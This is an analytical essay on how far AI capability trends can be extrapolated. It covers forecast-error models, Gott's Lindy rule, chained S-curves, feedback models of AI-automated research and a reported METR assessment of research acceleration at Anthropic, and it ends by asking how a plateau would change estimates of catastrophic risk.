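Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, calculated how large forecast errors should be. They modeled the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift, in which it changes each year by a fixed amount (the drift) plus a random shock. Each shock has a permanent effect because next year's cost starts from this year's.

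A forecaster estimates the drift from the last m yearly changes and extends it τ years ahead. If K is the standard deviation of one year's shock, τ independent shocks have a combined variance of K²τ. The estimated drift is also slightly wrong, with a variance of K²/m. The forecaster repeats that mistake for τ years, which adds K²τ²/m. So

variance of the forecast error = K²(τ + τ²/m)

With seven years of data, error in the estimated drift matters more than the shocks in any forecast more than seven years ahead.

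Farmer and Lafond tested this on 53 technologies with 6,391 forecasts of up to twenty years, each made from only five yearly changes. The errors grew with the length of the forecast as the equation predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. To match them, Farmer and Lafond had to assume that 63% of each year's shock carried over into the following year's change. Costs sometimes left their trends altogether, but not often or badly enough to make forecasting hopeless. Beyond about eleven years, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast, as we would expect if the S-curve objection were right, but there are few data at that distance.

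These results make extrapolation look somewhat more reliable than it is. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. They judged this from the complete records, including the years they then forecast. A forecaster in 1970 could not have known to leave out nuclear power. But experts didn't forecast it well either. For decades, they underestimated American nuclear costs by a factor of about three.

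Technologies that improved faster were also more erratic, with yearly shocks about three-quarters as large as the yearly improvement. That makes it possible to translate the error into years, whatever the speed of the trend. For a trend with seven years of data, and allowing for shocks that carry over, the equation gives roughly these ranges:

| Trend reaches the milestone in | Actual arrival, about two times in three |
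|---|---|
| 10 years | 6½ to 18 years |
| 20 years | 14 to 34 years |
| 50 years | 35 to 83 years |

A ten-year forecast of a date is rough but useful, while a fifty-year forecast only narrows the date to a span of about half a century. The fifty-year estimate rests mostly on theory, because only one of the 53 records, for American milk, was long enough to test a forecast that far ahead.

Forecasts of the level AI will reach by a given date are much worse. If the time horizon doubles every four months, an error of five years is 15 doublings, or a factor of about 33,000. Neither study included AI. Both measured the cost of making the same product, whereas the risk forecasts depend on AI doing things it couldn't do before.

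A forecaster who doesn't know the right curve could also average several. Meade and Islam (1998), in *Technological Forecasting*, collected 29 growth curves from the literature and sorted them into three classes by when the inflection point comes. In tests on simulated data, they found it easier to identify the right class than the best curve, and combined forecasts tended to be more accurate than individual ones.

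This advice is sensible for short forecasts but doesn't help much when the curves are far apart. Suppose a 16-hour time horizon either keeps doubling every four months or follows an S-curve with a ceiling of 160 hours. In four years the exponential reaches about 65,500 hours, while the S-curve is near its ceiling. The ordinary average of the two is about 33,000 hours, and the geometric average, which takes the midpoint on a logarithmic scale, is about 3,200. The two averages differ tenfold, and neither is close to the value on either curve.

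### Gott's argument and the Lindy rule

The Lindy rule is to assume that a trend will last about as long again as it already has. It is a default for people who know almost nothing about the trend except its age. The best-known argument for it comes from the Princeton astrophysicist J. Richard Gott, in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993). The Copernican principle is the idea that we probably don't occupy a special place in the universe, and Gott extended it to our place in time.

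If we come across something at a random moment in its life, there is a 95% chance that we are in the middle 95% of that life, when between 1/40 and 39/40 of it is over. Its future is then between 1/39 and 39 times as long as its past. Gott applied this to humanity, which is about 200,000 years old, and got a 95% chance that it will last between 5,100 and 7.8 million more years.

Scott Alexander applied the rule to AI in May 2026, in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*. He dated the current trend from 2019, so it was seven years old, and gave it a 22% chance of ending within the next two years. This figure follows from Gott's argument if the share of the trend's life already over is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The trend ends within two years only if its whole life is shorter than nine years, which means that more than 7/9 of it is over. The chance of that is 2/9. In general, a trend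 of age a has a chance of a/(a + t) of lasting at least t more years, so the AI trend has a 41% chance (7/17) of lasting at least ten more years and a 12% chance (7/57) of lasting at least fifty.

These numbers depend heavily on when the trend began. Many researchers date the start of modern AI to 2012, when a neural network won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin. But the time horizon began to double faster in 2024, so someone could argue that the present trend started then.

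| Trend dated from | Ends within 2 years | Lasts 10 more years | Lasts 50 more years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 12.5% | 58% | 22% |
| 2019 | 22% | 41% | 12% |
| 2024 | 50% | 17% | 4% |

Alexander admits that most people choose 2019 as the start date somewhat arbitrarily. The rule doesn't specify which start date to use, and using 2024 instead more than doubles his estimate of the chance that the trend ends early.

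He also writes that the trend should continue "on average" for another seven years, but seven years is the median, and the mean is infinite. The mean is the sum of the chances that the trend is still going at each future date. The chance after t years is 7/(7 + t), which shrinks so slowly that the sum grows without limit. The rule also gives a 2.5% chance that the trend lasts more than another 273 years, which nobody believes about a time horizon that doubles every few months.

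Astral Codex Ten presents the rule as a forecast of when a trend changes shape, and AI progress could change shape by speeding up as well as by slowing down. The 22% therefore includes the chance that AI starts to improve much faster within two years, so the chance of a slowdown in that time must be lower.

### Does the rule work?

Gott tested his formula on things that were under way on 27 May 1993, the day his paper came out. He reports in *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program* (2007) that 44 plays and musicals were running in New York that day. Forty had since closed, all within the predicted limits. Of the 313 heads of state and government in power that day, the formula had proved correct for 295 and wrong for 17, with one case still undecided.

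That is close to the predicted 95%, but the upper limit is 1,521 times the lower one, so these results are weak evidence for the much more precise claim that a trend has a 22% chance of ending within two years. The odds can also be wrong for a particular play or leader even if they are right across a large group. For example, a leader in the first week of a fixed four-year term will probably last much more than another week.

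The results on technology costs are a better test here. If a five-year-old trend follows the Lindy rule, and progress stops when the trend ends, the next twenty years will bring only about eight years' worth of progress on average. Farmer and Lafond extrapolated from five yearly changes and found progress only slightly slower than forecast at long range. Some of those trends were much older than five years, and leaving out the 13 failures made the forecasts look more accurate. Still, the gap between the two results is large enough to suggest that when costs leave a trend, they usually keep falling, but at a different pace.

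Gott's argument also works only if the observer arrives at a random moment. He wouldn't use it at a wedding to predict how long the marriage will last, because guests come to see the beginning. People don't look at AI trends at random moments either. Suppose the number of articles about AI doubles every year until the trend breaks. Half of the articles ever written during the trend will then appear in its last year, and someone reading a randomly chosen one should expect the break to be close. But if most people notice a technology early, like the wedding guests, the rule will give too short a forecast.

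Gott's rule also requires that the forecaster not know how long such things usually last. The physicist Carlton Caves has been a persistent critic of the rule, and Caves (2000), in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, allows it only "a grain of truth". He proposed testing it on 24 dogs that belonged to members of his department. Gott expected his 95% limits to do well for the group as a whole, and they probably did. But the rule gives a 14-year-old dog an even chance of reaching 28, and the oldest dog on record when Gott wrote had lived 29.4 years. Anyone who knows roughly how long dogs live can make a much better forecast.

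Gott accepts that more information gives better predictions. Bill Clinton had been president for 127 days when the 1993 paper came out, so the formula predicted that he would serve between 3 and 4,953 more days. Using the constitutional limit of two terms and the record of earlier presidents, Gott narrowed this to between 226 and 2,796 more days, and Clinton left office 2,795 days after the paper came out.

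### What known limits do to the rule

Sceptics can reply to Alexander that AI is more like Clinton's presidency than like an object of unknown origin. We know that developers need chips, electricity and money, and roughly how fast they can get them. A trend that uses up a limited supply also ages, as dogs do, so the seven years it has already lasted may be a reason to expect it to end sooner. On this view, a rule meant for cases where we know very little should not override estimates of how much of the supply is left.

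A known limit changes the forecast that Gott's formula gives, and we can calculate by how much. The formula follows from Bayes' theorem if, before looking at the trend's age, we consider the trend as likely to last between 100 and 1,000 years as between 1 and 10. If we keep that assumption but rule out any end later than 2033, when spending by the largest technology companies would, at its present growth rate, approach the world's total investment, the results change substantially. For a trend dating from 2019, the chance of ending within two years rises from 22% to 44%, the chance of lasting ten more years falls to zero, and the median remaining life falls from seven years to two years and four months.

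But the 2033 limit applies to the growth of spending, and AI capability can keep its pace after that if algorithms improve fast enough to compensate. A sceptic who applies the limit to capability has to explain why algorithms won't improve that fast. Alexander demands this kind of explanation from people who say AI will never reach some frightening level. If they claim to understand the process, he wants their figures for data centre growth and algorithmic progress, and an explanation of where they think existing models such as the AI Futures Project's go wrong. Otherwise, he wants to know why they expect the trend to end earlier than the Lindy rule implies.

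The demand is reasonable. The estimates by Epoch AI, Ord, and Whitfill and colleagues meet much of it, but the slogan that every exponential ends meets none of it. Alexander thinks detailed forecasts show that AI can keep scaling at about the current rate for a few more years, and he treats the rule as a fallback for people who distrust those forecasts.

The same demand applies to forecasters who expect the trend to last for decades. By Alexander's rule, a trend dating from 2019 has a 59% chance of ending within ten years and an 88% chance of ending within fifty. Someone who extends today's doubling time to 2076 therefore needs a model at least as much as someone who expects a plateau in 2028. Short forecasts are much easier to defend. If the time horizon starts at 16 hours and doubles every four months, it reaches about six working months in two years, and under the rule, the trend has a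 78% chance of lasting that long.

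## New technologies and automated research as ways past a plateau

Anyone who expects AI to keep improving for decades has to explain what will drive the growth after today's methods reach their limits. Forecasters have two main answers. One, from Ray Kurzweil, is that a new technology takes over whenever an old one levels off. The other, which develops I. J. Good's idea of an intelligence explosion, is that AI will do the research that finds new methods, and will do it faster as it improves.

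### Kurzweil's chain of S-curves

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil charted how many calculations per second a thousand dollars had bought since about 1900. The machines on the chart used five technologies: electromechanical parts, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors, and chips that hold many transistors. Each technology had its limits, but the line through all the machines kept rising and steepening. Kurzweil thought this happened because customers still want faster machines when a technology nears its limits, so companies spend more on finding a replacement, which then starts its own S-curve.

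This explains fairly well why replacements appear, but it doesn't guarantee they appear in time. If the old technology has stopped improving and its successor has only a hundredth of its performance, the successor needs 6.6 doublings to catch up. That takes a little over two years if it doubles every four months, and thirteen years if it doubles every two years, as transistor counts did. To avoid a plateau, engineers need a crude version of the successor long before the old technology stops improving.

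Chipmakers brought extreme ultraviolet light into mass production more than a decade later than planned, but they could absorb the delay because optical lithography also lasted much longer than they had expected. A chart of airspeed drawn in 1965 would have shown the same pattern Kurzweil saw in computing, with jets replacing propellers and the record climbing throughout. But aircraft makers never found buyers for a successor to the jet, and the record has hardly moved since.

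AI developers have an advantage because their new techniques tend to build on the old ones. When OpenAI introduced reasoning models, it trained them from existing language models, so they didn't have to catch up from a hundredth of the older models' performance. Developers can also spend enormous sums searching for the next technique, at least while investors stay optimistic. It's reasonable to expect more techniques like reasoning. But if the time horizon grows through staggered S-curves, as Ge and colleagues propose, the trend also depends on when each new technique arrives, which we can't infer from Kurzweil's argument.

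### Modis's larger curve

Modis answered that the chain of S-curves is part of a larger S-curve. A new computing technology can overcome the limits of the old one, but all computing technologies are limited by the same physics, the energy available on Earth and demand in the same economy.

If he's right, each new technique should eventually bring a smaller improvement than the last, or take longer to arrive. For example, if three successive techniques multiply performance by ten, then five, then two, the larger S-curve they form is starting to flatten. But early on that curve, successive techniques would bring nearly equal improvements, and nobody could tell from them whether growth would ever level off.

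In 2002, Modis tried to locate the larger curve by fitting a logistic curve to a list of turning points in the history of the universe, life and civilisation. He concluded that the pace of change was at about its peak. But an early logistic fit tends to put the inflection point, where growth is fastest, near the latest data regardless of where it really is, as Sandberg and colleagues found in their simulated epidemic.

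### The feedback model

The case for AI-driven research doesn't depend on the next technique arriving by luck. In its usual form, it adapts a model that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to explain economic growth:

growth rate of A = k × H × A^a / A^b

A is AI capability, and k is a constant. H is everything that developers put into research from outside the loop, such as staff and computers for experiments. The exponent a measures how much improvements in AI speed up research, and b measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the easy ones run out. If H stays fixed, each doubling of capability takes less time than the last when a is larger than b, and more time when b is larger.

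Suppose the first doubling of capability takes a year. In the accelerating case, each doubling of capability also doubles the amount of research done per month, while the next doubling requires 1.5 times as much research as the last. Each doubling therefore takes 1.5/2, or 75%, as long as the one before, so the second takes nine months. In the fading case, each doubling raises research per month 1.5-fold, but the next requires twice as much research. Each doubling then takes a third longer than the one before, so the second takes 16 months.

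| Doubling | Accelerating case | Fading case |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 9 months | 16 months |
| Third | 6.8 months | 21 months |
| Fourth | 5.1 months | 28 months |
| Tenth | 0.9 months | 160 months |
| All ten | 3.8 years | 50 years |

In the accelerating case, capability becomes infinite after four years, which can't happen. Toby Ord finds in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that this kind of growth is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest. Each round of improvement takes time, because developers have to train an improved AI before it can improve the next one. Capability can become infinite in a finite time only if the time per round shrinks rapidly towards zero. In the example, the sixth doubling takes under three months, less than the 100 days or so that GPT-4's training run reportedly took. Ord also shows that growth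 can be faster than exponential without ever becoming infinite, so a minimum training time doesn't rule out a very fast acceleration.

The fading case isn't a plateau either. Capability keeps growing without a ceiling, only more and more slowly. And in reality H doesn't stay fixed, because developers keep hiring people and buying chips. If H grows at a steady rate n, growth in capability settles at n/(b − a). Without any help from AI it would settle at n/b. So feedback that is too weak to sustain itself still makes progress permanently faster:

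| Strength of the feedback (a/b) | Pace of progress compared with no feedback |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times |
| 0.2 | 1.25 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.8 | 5 times |
| 1 or more | never settles, keeps accelerating |

If the feedback from AI-assisted research has a strength below 1, it multiplies the growth that comes from adding staff and compute. If growth in staff and compute halves, progress eventually halves too, however much AI is helping. A shortage of chips or electricity would therefore slow AI progress much as sceptics expect, so the S-curve objection based on scarce inputs is strong in this case. Above 1, the objection is weak because progress can speed up even if developers never buy another chip.

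### How much harder ideas become to find

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues gave the best-known evidence that research becomes less productive over time. They compared Moore's law, the steady doubling of transistors on a chip, with the research effort behind it, measured as the industry's research spending divided by the wages of skilled workers. Between 1971 and 2014 that effort grew 18-fold while the pace of doubling stayed the same, so the average researcher in 2014 contributed about an eighteenth as much as one in 1971. They found similar declines in farming, medicine and the American economy as a whole.

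Transistor density doubled about 21 times in those 43 years, while research effort doubled about four times, so each doubling of density needed only about 14% more effort than the one before. If doubling the density had made chip researchers even 15% more productive, the feedback loop would have been strong enough to accelerate. The 18-fold rise in research effort therefore doesn't show that feedback must fade, though sceptics often cite it as if it did.

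The same study also contains much better evidence for the sceptics. Across the whole economy, each doubling of productivity made the next about eight times as hard. A feedback loop with those returns would fade quickly unless doubling productivity also multiplied research output more than eightfold. AI research could resemble either chips or the whole economy. Its algorithms have improved extremely fast, as chips have, but the people and compute devoted to them have also grown fast. The returns depend on how fast the algorithms have improved relative to the growth in those inputs.

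In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues more broadly that sustained acceleration is an extraordinary claim and that its supporters have given far too little evidence for it. Besides the growing difficulty of finding ideas, he cites physical limits and bottlenecks, and he notes that exponential growth in computing has produced only linear improvement at tasks such as chess, Go and weather forecasting.

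The point about chess depends on how skill is measured. Chess players use Elo ratings, on which every 400-point gain multiplies a player's expected odds against a given opponent by ten, so a steady rise in Elo means exponential growth in those odds. Neither Elo nor the odds show whether a better AI finds research ideas faster, which the model depends on.

Thorstad is right that physics limits what an algorithm can do with a given amount of compute, but researchers are probably far from that limit. Cotra's biological anchors report estimates how much compute a person needs to learn everything they know by age 32, and xAI used about 500 times that much to train Grok 4. If an AI could learn as efficiently as a person, efficiency could still double about nine times. The comparison favors optimists about further progress, though, because it doesn't count what a person inherits from evolution.

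His argument about bottlenecks is stronger. Suppose AI can speed up 80% of the work in a research project and has no effect on the rest. If it does its share ten times as fast, the project finishes 3.6 times as fast. If it does its share instantly, the project finishes five times as fast, and no further improvement in AI will help until it can do some of the remaining 20%.

### Experiments need scarce compute

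The most likely bottleneck in AI research is compute for experiments. Researchers usually can't tell whether an idea works until they train a model with it, so even a thousand brilliant automated researchers would have to wait for chips to run their experiments.

How much this matters depends on how easily good thinking can replace experiments, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. The table shows what happens if AI multiplies the research work a company can do while its compute for experiments stays the same, assuming the two initially matter equally.

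| How well thinking replaces experiments (elasticity) | Research output with 10 times the labour | With 100 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly (infinite) | 5.5 times | 50.5 times |
| Moderately (1) | 3.2 times | 10 times |
| Poorly (0.5) | 1.8 times | 1.98 times |
| Not at all (0) | no change | no change |

If the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is 1, more labour always raises research output, though by less and less. At an elasticity of 0.5, output cannot double until the company gets more compute, so an intelligence explosion that relied only on better software would stop almost as soon as it started.

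Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Two versions of their model gave opposite answers. In the first, which counts all research compute equally, labour replaces compute easily. In the second, researchers need experiments close to the size of the latest models, so each experiment needs more compute as models grow, and labour hardly replaces compute. Four companies over ten years provide too little data to choose between the versions, and the choice matters more than almost anything else in this debate.

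Bottlenecks can also appear gradually. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* describes an argument by the economists Jones and Tonetti that as AI workers multiply, tasks only people can do increasingly hold back production across the whole economy, so each additional AI worker contributes less. The article says such bottlenecks matter but calculates that AI can stay ahead of them by taking over new tasks quickly enough. It also finds that if the feedback is only slightly stronger than explosive growth requires, decades could pass before anyone noticed the explosion. With a feedback strength of 1.05, growth would therefore look much like an ordinary exponential for most of the period the risk forecasts cover.

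### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Until November 2026, outsiders had to judge the strength of the feedback almost entirely from company statements. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the first outside investigation with extensive access to a leading developer's data.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, who worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models. According to the data summary Zvi quotes, METR saw test scores for unreleased models, records of algorithmic efficiency and training compute, staff numbers, internal surveys and spending on AI agents. Anthropic withheld a few items as too sensitive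 and excluded some topics from the interviews.

METR measured progress mainly with Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (AECI). It found that Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

That interval covers only some of the uncertainty. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and that it falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations for the lower figure. The first is that Anthropic's earlier models may have been better than their scores on its index suggested, in which case 1.9 overstates the acceleration. The second is that other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would make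 the comparison misleading.

The acceleration is also harder to see from outside. Anthropic had reported a figure of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model. According to Infobae, METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of these, which finished training between July and October. Zvi concedes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that Anthropic made one jump with Claude Mythos Preview and otherwise improved at the old pace.

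METR's index mostly covers tasks that a program or another AI can grade. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR warns progress on messier work may not have accelerated as much. The earlier period may also have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not a cause. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the present acceleration, and thought other causes had played a larger part in late 2025. Ruling out training compute doesn't quite answer Tadepalli's suspicion that Anthropic's researchers simply had more compute for experiments, since experiments and training are separate uses of chips. METR's conclusions also don't explain why the time horizon started to grow faster in 2024, before the period METR was investigating.

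METR found no major bottleneck over the next twelve months, including in compute for experiments. It had no confidence in this finding, because it had changed its mind several times as new information came in. A year without a major bottleneck also means little for a forecast that runs to 2050.

METR's report was about a hundred pages long before Anthropic redacted it. METR's agreement with Anthropic let the company remove anything that wasn't public and let METR disclose that material had been removed. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish says that the redacted details are commercially sensitive and could give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster. He accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

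His reason is plausible, and a company that wanted to hide the acceleration wouldn't have invited METR. But Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, and investors may like to hear that its research is speeding up. Readers can check at least the outline of the benchmark result, but they have to trust METR's judgment on the 80% figure and the lack of bottlenecks, which matter more to the feedback model.

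### Cotra's calculation

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) called METR's assessment the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the public version. She worked backwards from the doubled pace to estimate how much AI must be helping each researcher.

Capability depends on training compute as well as algorithms. If the two used to contribute equally to progress and only algorithms sped up, algorithms must now improve three times as fast as before for the overall rate of progress to double. If algorithms used to contribute 60%, they must improve 2.7 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for some uncertainty about the size of the acceleration.

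Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. She assumes that the two matter equally and that the elasticity of substitution between them is 1, so with compute fixed, research output grows as the square root of labour. To get two to three times the output from the same compute, Anthropic would need four to nine times the labour. It would need still more by now, because a year of faster progress has used up the easier ideas. She estimates about ten times the labour, which she compares to giving every researcher ten days of work for each day that passes outside.

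Anthropic's employees gave a similar answer in informal polls, estimating that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Cotra finds the agreement surprisingly good, but METR considered the polls very weak evidence, according to Infobae, because employees answered with little effort and because speeding up one person doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor. The calculation also depends heavily on the elasticity. At 0.5, no amount of extra labour could triple research output without more compute. If METR is right about the acceleration and its cause, either compute limits research less than that elasticity implies or Anthropic greatly expanded its experiments.

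Her extrapolation, which she calls naive, reaches superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds, as in the accelerating case above. Better AI would speed researchers up further, and they would then produce better AI sooner.

But her own model gives a reason for doubt. Because ideas keep getting harder to find, Anthropic needs ever more help from AI just to keep its new pace. Suppose its staff doubles and its compute for experiments quadruples every year, as they did before the speedup. That adds up to three doublings of research inputs a year. To keep algorithms improving 2.5 times as fast as before, Anthropic needs 7.5 doublings a year, so the help from AI has to supply the other 4.5 by growing about 23-fold a year. If staff instead grew 1.5-fold and compute 2.5-fold a year, both before and after the speedup, the help from AI would still have to grow about sevenfold a year.

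If the employees' estimates doubled in four months and keep doubling at that rate, they will grow eightfold in a year. That would roughly sustain the faster pace under the second set of assumptions, but the pace would slow under the first, and an explosion would require faster growth in the estimates. The polls are too unreliable to settle the matter, but they support the one-year extrapolation less clearly than a 12-fold speed-up seems to.

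### Is the loop strong enough?

Before METR's assessment appeared, Tom Cunningham, Parker Whitfill and seven other economists tried to analyse the feedback more systematically in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). They break the loop into separate effects, estimate each one and combine them. In a note METR (2026) published in July, Whitfill and Cunningham explain that they avoid "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term. Some people use it for any feedback from AI to AI research, which already exists, and others only for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. The economists ask instead whether the feedback is strong enough for "self-sustaining acceleration".

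Whitfill and Cunningham think the most uncertain part of the calculation is the effect of better AI on algorithmic progress, which is the exponent a in the model above. They list several ways an acceleration could stop early. Data or compute could run short, or AI could become very good at research without improving much at anything else. They don't find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They call their numerical estimates "very loose" and a first draft, so the estimates don't establish where the threshold lies.

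Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, is more definite. In September he calculated that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He agrees that AI already helps to improve AI, and expects progress to be extremely fast compared with almost any other technology. But he argues that real research is much harder than benchmarks, that impressive gains on paper yield sharply diminishing returns, and that developers may need better AI just to maintain the current pace. Cotra agrees with him on the last point. Naam saw no sign of acceleration at the time, but admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same.

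METR's assessment came out less than six weeks later. In the feedback model, Naam's estimate that the loop is five to ten times too weak means a strength of 0.1 to 0.2, which makes progress 1.1 to 1.25 times as fast. METR's central figures imply that AI alone made Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast, a strength of about 0.4. So Naam probably underestimated the feedback, at least at Anthropic. But if the acceleration was only 1.3, the lowest figure that METR said wouldn't surprise it, AI alone accounts for a factor of about 1.24, which fits the stronger end of Naam's estimate.

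Even METR's highest figure, 3, gives a strength of about 0.6, well below the self-sustaining threshold of 1. Naam could fairly claim that a loop below that threshold would produce a doubled pace. But this argument assumes that the pace has settled, and one year is probably too short for that. If the speed-up is still building, today's 1.7 is an early point on a rising curve, and the strength could be above 1. The strength could also be overestimated. If Anthropic's models suddenly became useful for research in 2026, the pace would have jumped once and would now drift down as the easier ideas ran out.

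More data from the same company could distinguish these cases. If staff and compute grow steadily, progress would slow during 2027 after a single jump, stay at about twice the old rate with a settled loop, and keep speeding up with a self-sustaining loop. METR would need separate figures for experiment compute and training compute, since extra experiments could also make progress keep speeding up without any help from AI. McCandlish says that Anthropic will soon publish its own analysis of its speed. Whitfill and Cunningham's paper lists further figures that they would like developers to release.

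## What a plateau would do to the risk

Growth may slow, as the S-curve objection predicts, if the feedback from AI-assisted research fades and chips or electricity run short. Sceptics often infer directly from such a slowdown that the risk is small. For example, Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) argues that exponential growth in a finite system "cannot go on forever", that language models have already stopped improving exponentially, and that there is "still plenty of time" to make superintelligence safe.

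Its evidence is now out of date. In July 2025 it said there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even as well as a human technician. Sixteen months later, METR attributed most of a large acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI. But even if AI progress had slowed when predicted, the argument would be incomplete, because it doesn't establish how capable AI must become to be dangerous.

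### Where growth could stop

A plateau would prevent the catastrophe that forecasters fear if AI capabilities stopped growing before they reached a dangerous level. With a later plateau, dangerous systems would still arrive about when forecast, then stop improving. Growth could also slow without stopping, which would delay the risk but not remove it.

Suppose someone is certain that growth in training compute will stop but doesn't know where. They think the ceiling is between ten and a million times today's level, with each tenfold step equally likely, and they think the same about the point where danger begins. If the two are unrelated, there is an even chance that growth stops before reaching the danger point, so certainty about a plateau only halves their estimate of the risk.

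If AI plateaued above the dangerous level, engineers could study it more easily than a technology that changes every few months, but less advanced developers would catch up. Epoch AI estimates that the price of a given level of capability falls at least fivefold a year. If that continued for three years after the leading models stopped improving, a system that had cost a billion dollars would cost eight million or less, and far more people could misuse it or lose control of it.

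### Reaching the dangerous level later

Suppose that dangerous AI needs ten thousand times as much compute as today's largest training run. This number is purely an assumption. Nobody knows how much compute such a system would need, or whether compute is the main thing that today's systems lack. The time it takes to close the gap is

years = log(gap) / log(yearly growth factor)

Training compute has recently grown about fivefold a year. If spending levelled off and developers gained only from cheaper chips, compute would grow about 1.4-fold a year.

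| Compute needed, compared with today | Growth of 5 times a year | Growth of 3 times a year | Growth of 1.4 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 3 years | 4 years | 14 years |
| 10,000 times | 6 years | 8 years | 27 years |
| 1 million times | 9 years | 13 years | 41 years |
| 100 million times | 11 years | 17 years | 55 years |

If the gap is ten-thousandfold, compute reaches the dangerous level in under six years with fast growth and in about 27 years, around 2054, with slow growth. Both dates fall within fifty years and before Carlsmith's deadline of 2070. Even at the slow rate, compute would grow about 20-million-fold in fifty years, so a slowdown this severe keeps dangerous AI out of a fifty-year forecast only if the gap is larger than that.

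The same slowdown would weaken a short forecast much more. Over three years, fivefold annual growth multiplies compute by 125, while 1.4-fold annual growth less than triples it. The S-curve objection is therefore strongest against forecasts of catastrophe by 2030, provided the slowdown starts soon, and rather weak against the ten-to-fifty-year forecasts that sceptics originally meant it to challenge.

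A sceptic can fairly doubt that chips will keep getting cheaper for 27 years. If they stopped after ten, compute would reach only 29 times today's level, far short of the assumed requirement of 10,000 times. Ten thousand times Grok 4's compute is also about 5 × 10^30 FLOP, which is within the range where Epoch AI expected latency to limit training runs.

Better algorithms would have the opposite effect. If they cut the compute requirement by a factor of 1.4 each year, which is much slower than recent estimates, the 27 years would shrink to 14. Large advances also remain possible if computing power reaches its physical limits, according to *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024), which borrows a formula from the philosopher Nick Bostrom:

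rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how little the system responds to that effort. More compute adds to the effort, while a better method can lower recalcitrance. The formula doesn't show that anyone will find such a method.

### Carlsmith's estimate with slower growth

Someone who accepts the rest of Carlsmith's reasoning can put the S-curve objection directly into his calculation. With a 30% chance that such systems are feasible by 2070, instead of his 65%, and his other five premises unchanged, the calculation is

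0.30 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.024

so his estimate of about 5% falls to about 2.4%.

Cutting the first premise's probability this far requires considerable confidence in a plateau. It assumes that in 54% of the futures where Carlsmith expected such systems by 2070, growth will stop or slow enough to keep them from being built by then. If growth only slows, part of the risk moves to the years after 2070, which his estimate doesn't cover.

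The result depends at least as much on the conditional risk, the chance of catastrophe if capable AI exists. Carlsmith's original premises imply a conditional risk of about 8%. His later overall estimate of over 10% implies at least 15% if he left the first premise unchanged, and Christiano's recent figures imply about 30%.

| Chance of capable AI | Conditional risk of 8% | Conditional risk of 15% | Conditional risk of 30% |
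|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| 30% | 2.4% | 4.5% | 9% |
| 10% | 0.8% | 1.5% | 3% |

Someone who doubts that capable AI will arrive by 2070 but shares Christiano's view of the danger would put the risk at 9%, well above Carlsmith's original total. A sceptic who kept Carlsmith's other numbers would have to put the chance of capable AI by 2070 at about 1% to get the risk below 0.1%.

### What people could do with extra time

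The discussion so far has treated the conditional risk as fixed, but slower growth could lower it. Researchers would have longer to learn how to control AI systems. Governments would have more time to pass laws and to staff new agencies with people who understand the technology, both of which take years. Companies could fix the software flaws that one generation of AI finds before a more capable generation can exploit them.

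People could also learn more from accidents. Suppose an investigation into an AI failure takes a year. If the time horizon doubles every four months, it has grown eightfold by the time the investigators report, and their advice may no longer apply. If it doubles every two years, it has grown by only about 40%.

A delay helps only if people use the time to prepare. Brookings supports research on misbehaviour in current models, but says that making superintelligence safe is "not today's most urgent AI research priority". If everyone follows that advice, a delay of twenty years could bring much less than twenty years of preparation. A long plateau might also make the danger look like a false alarm, and safety research could lose its funding.

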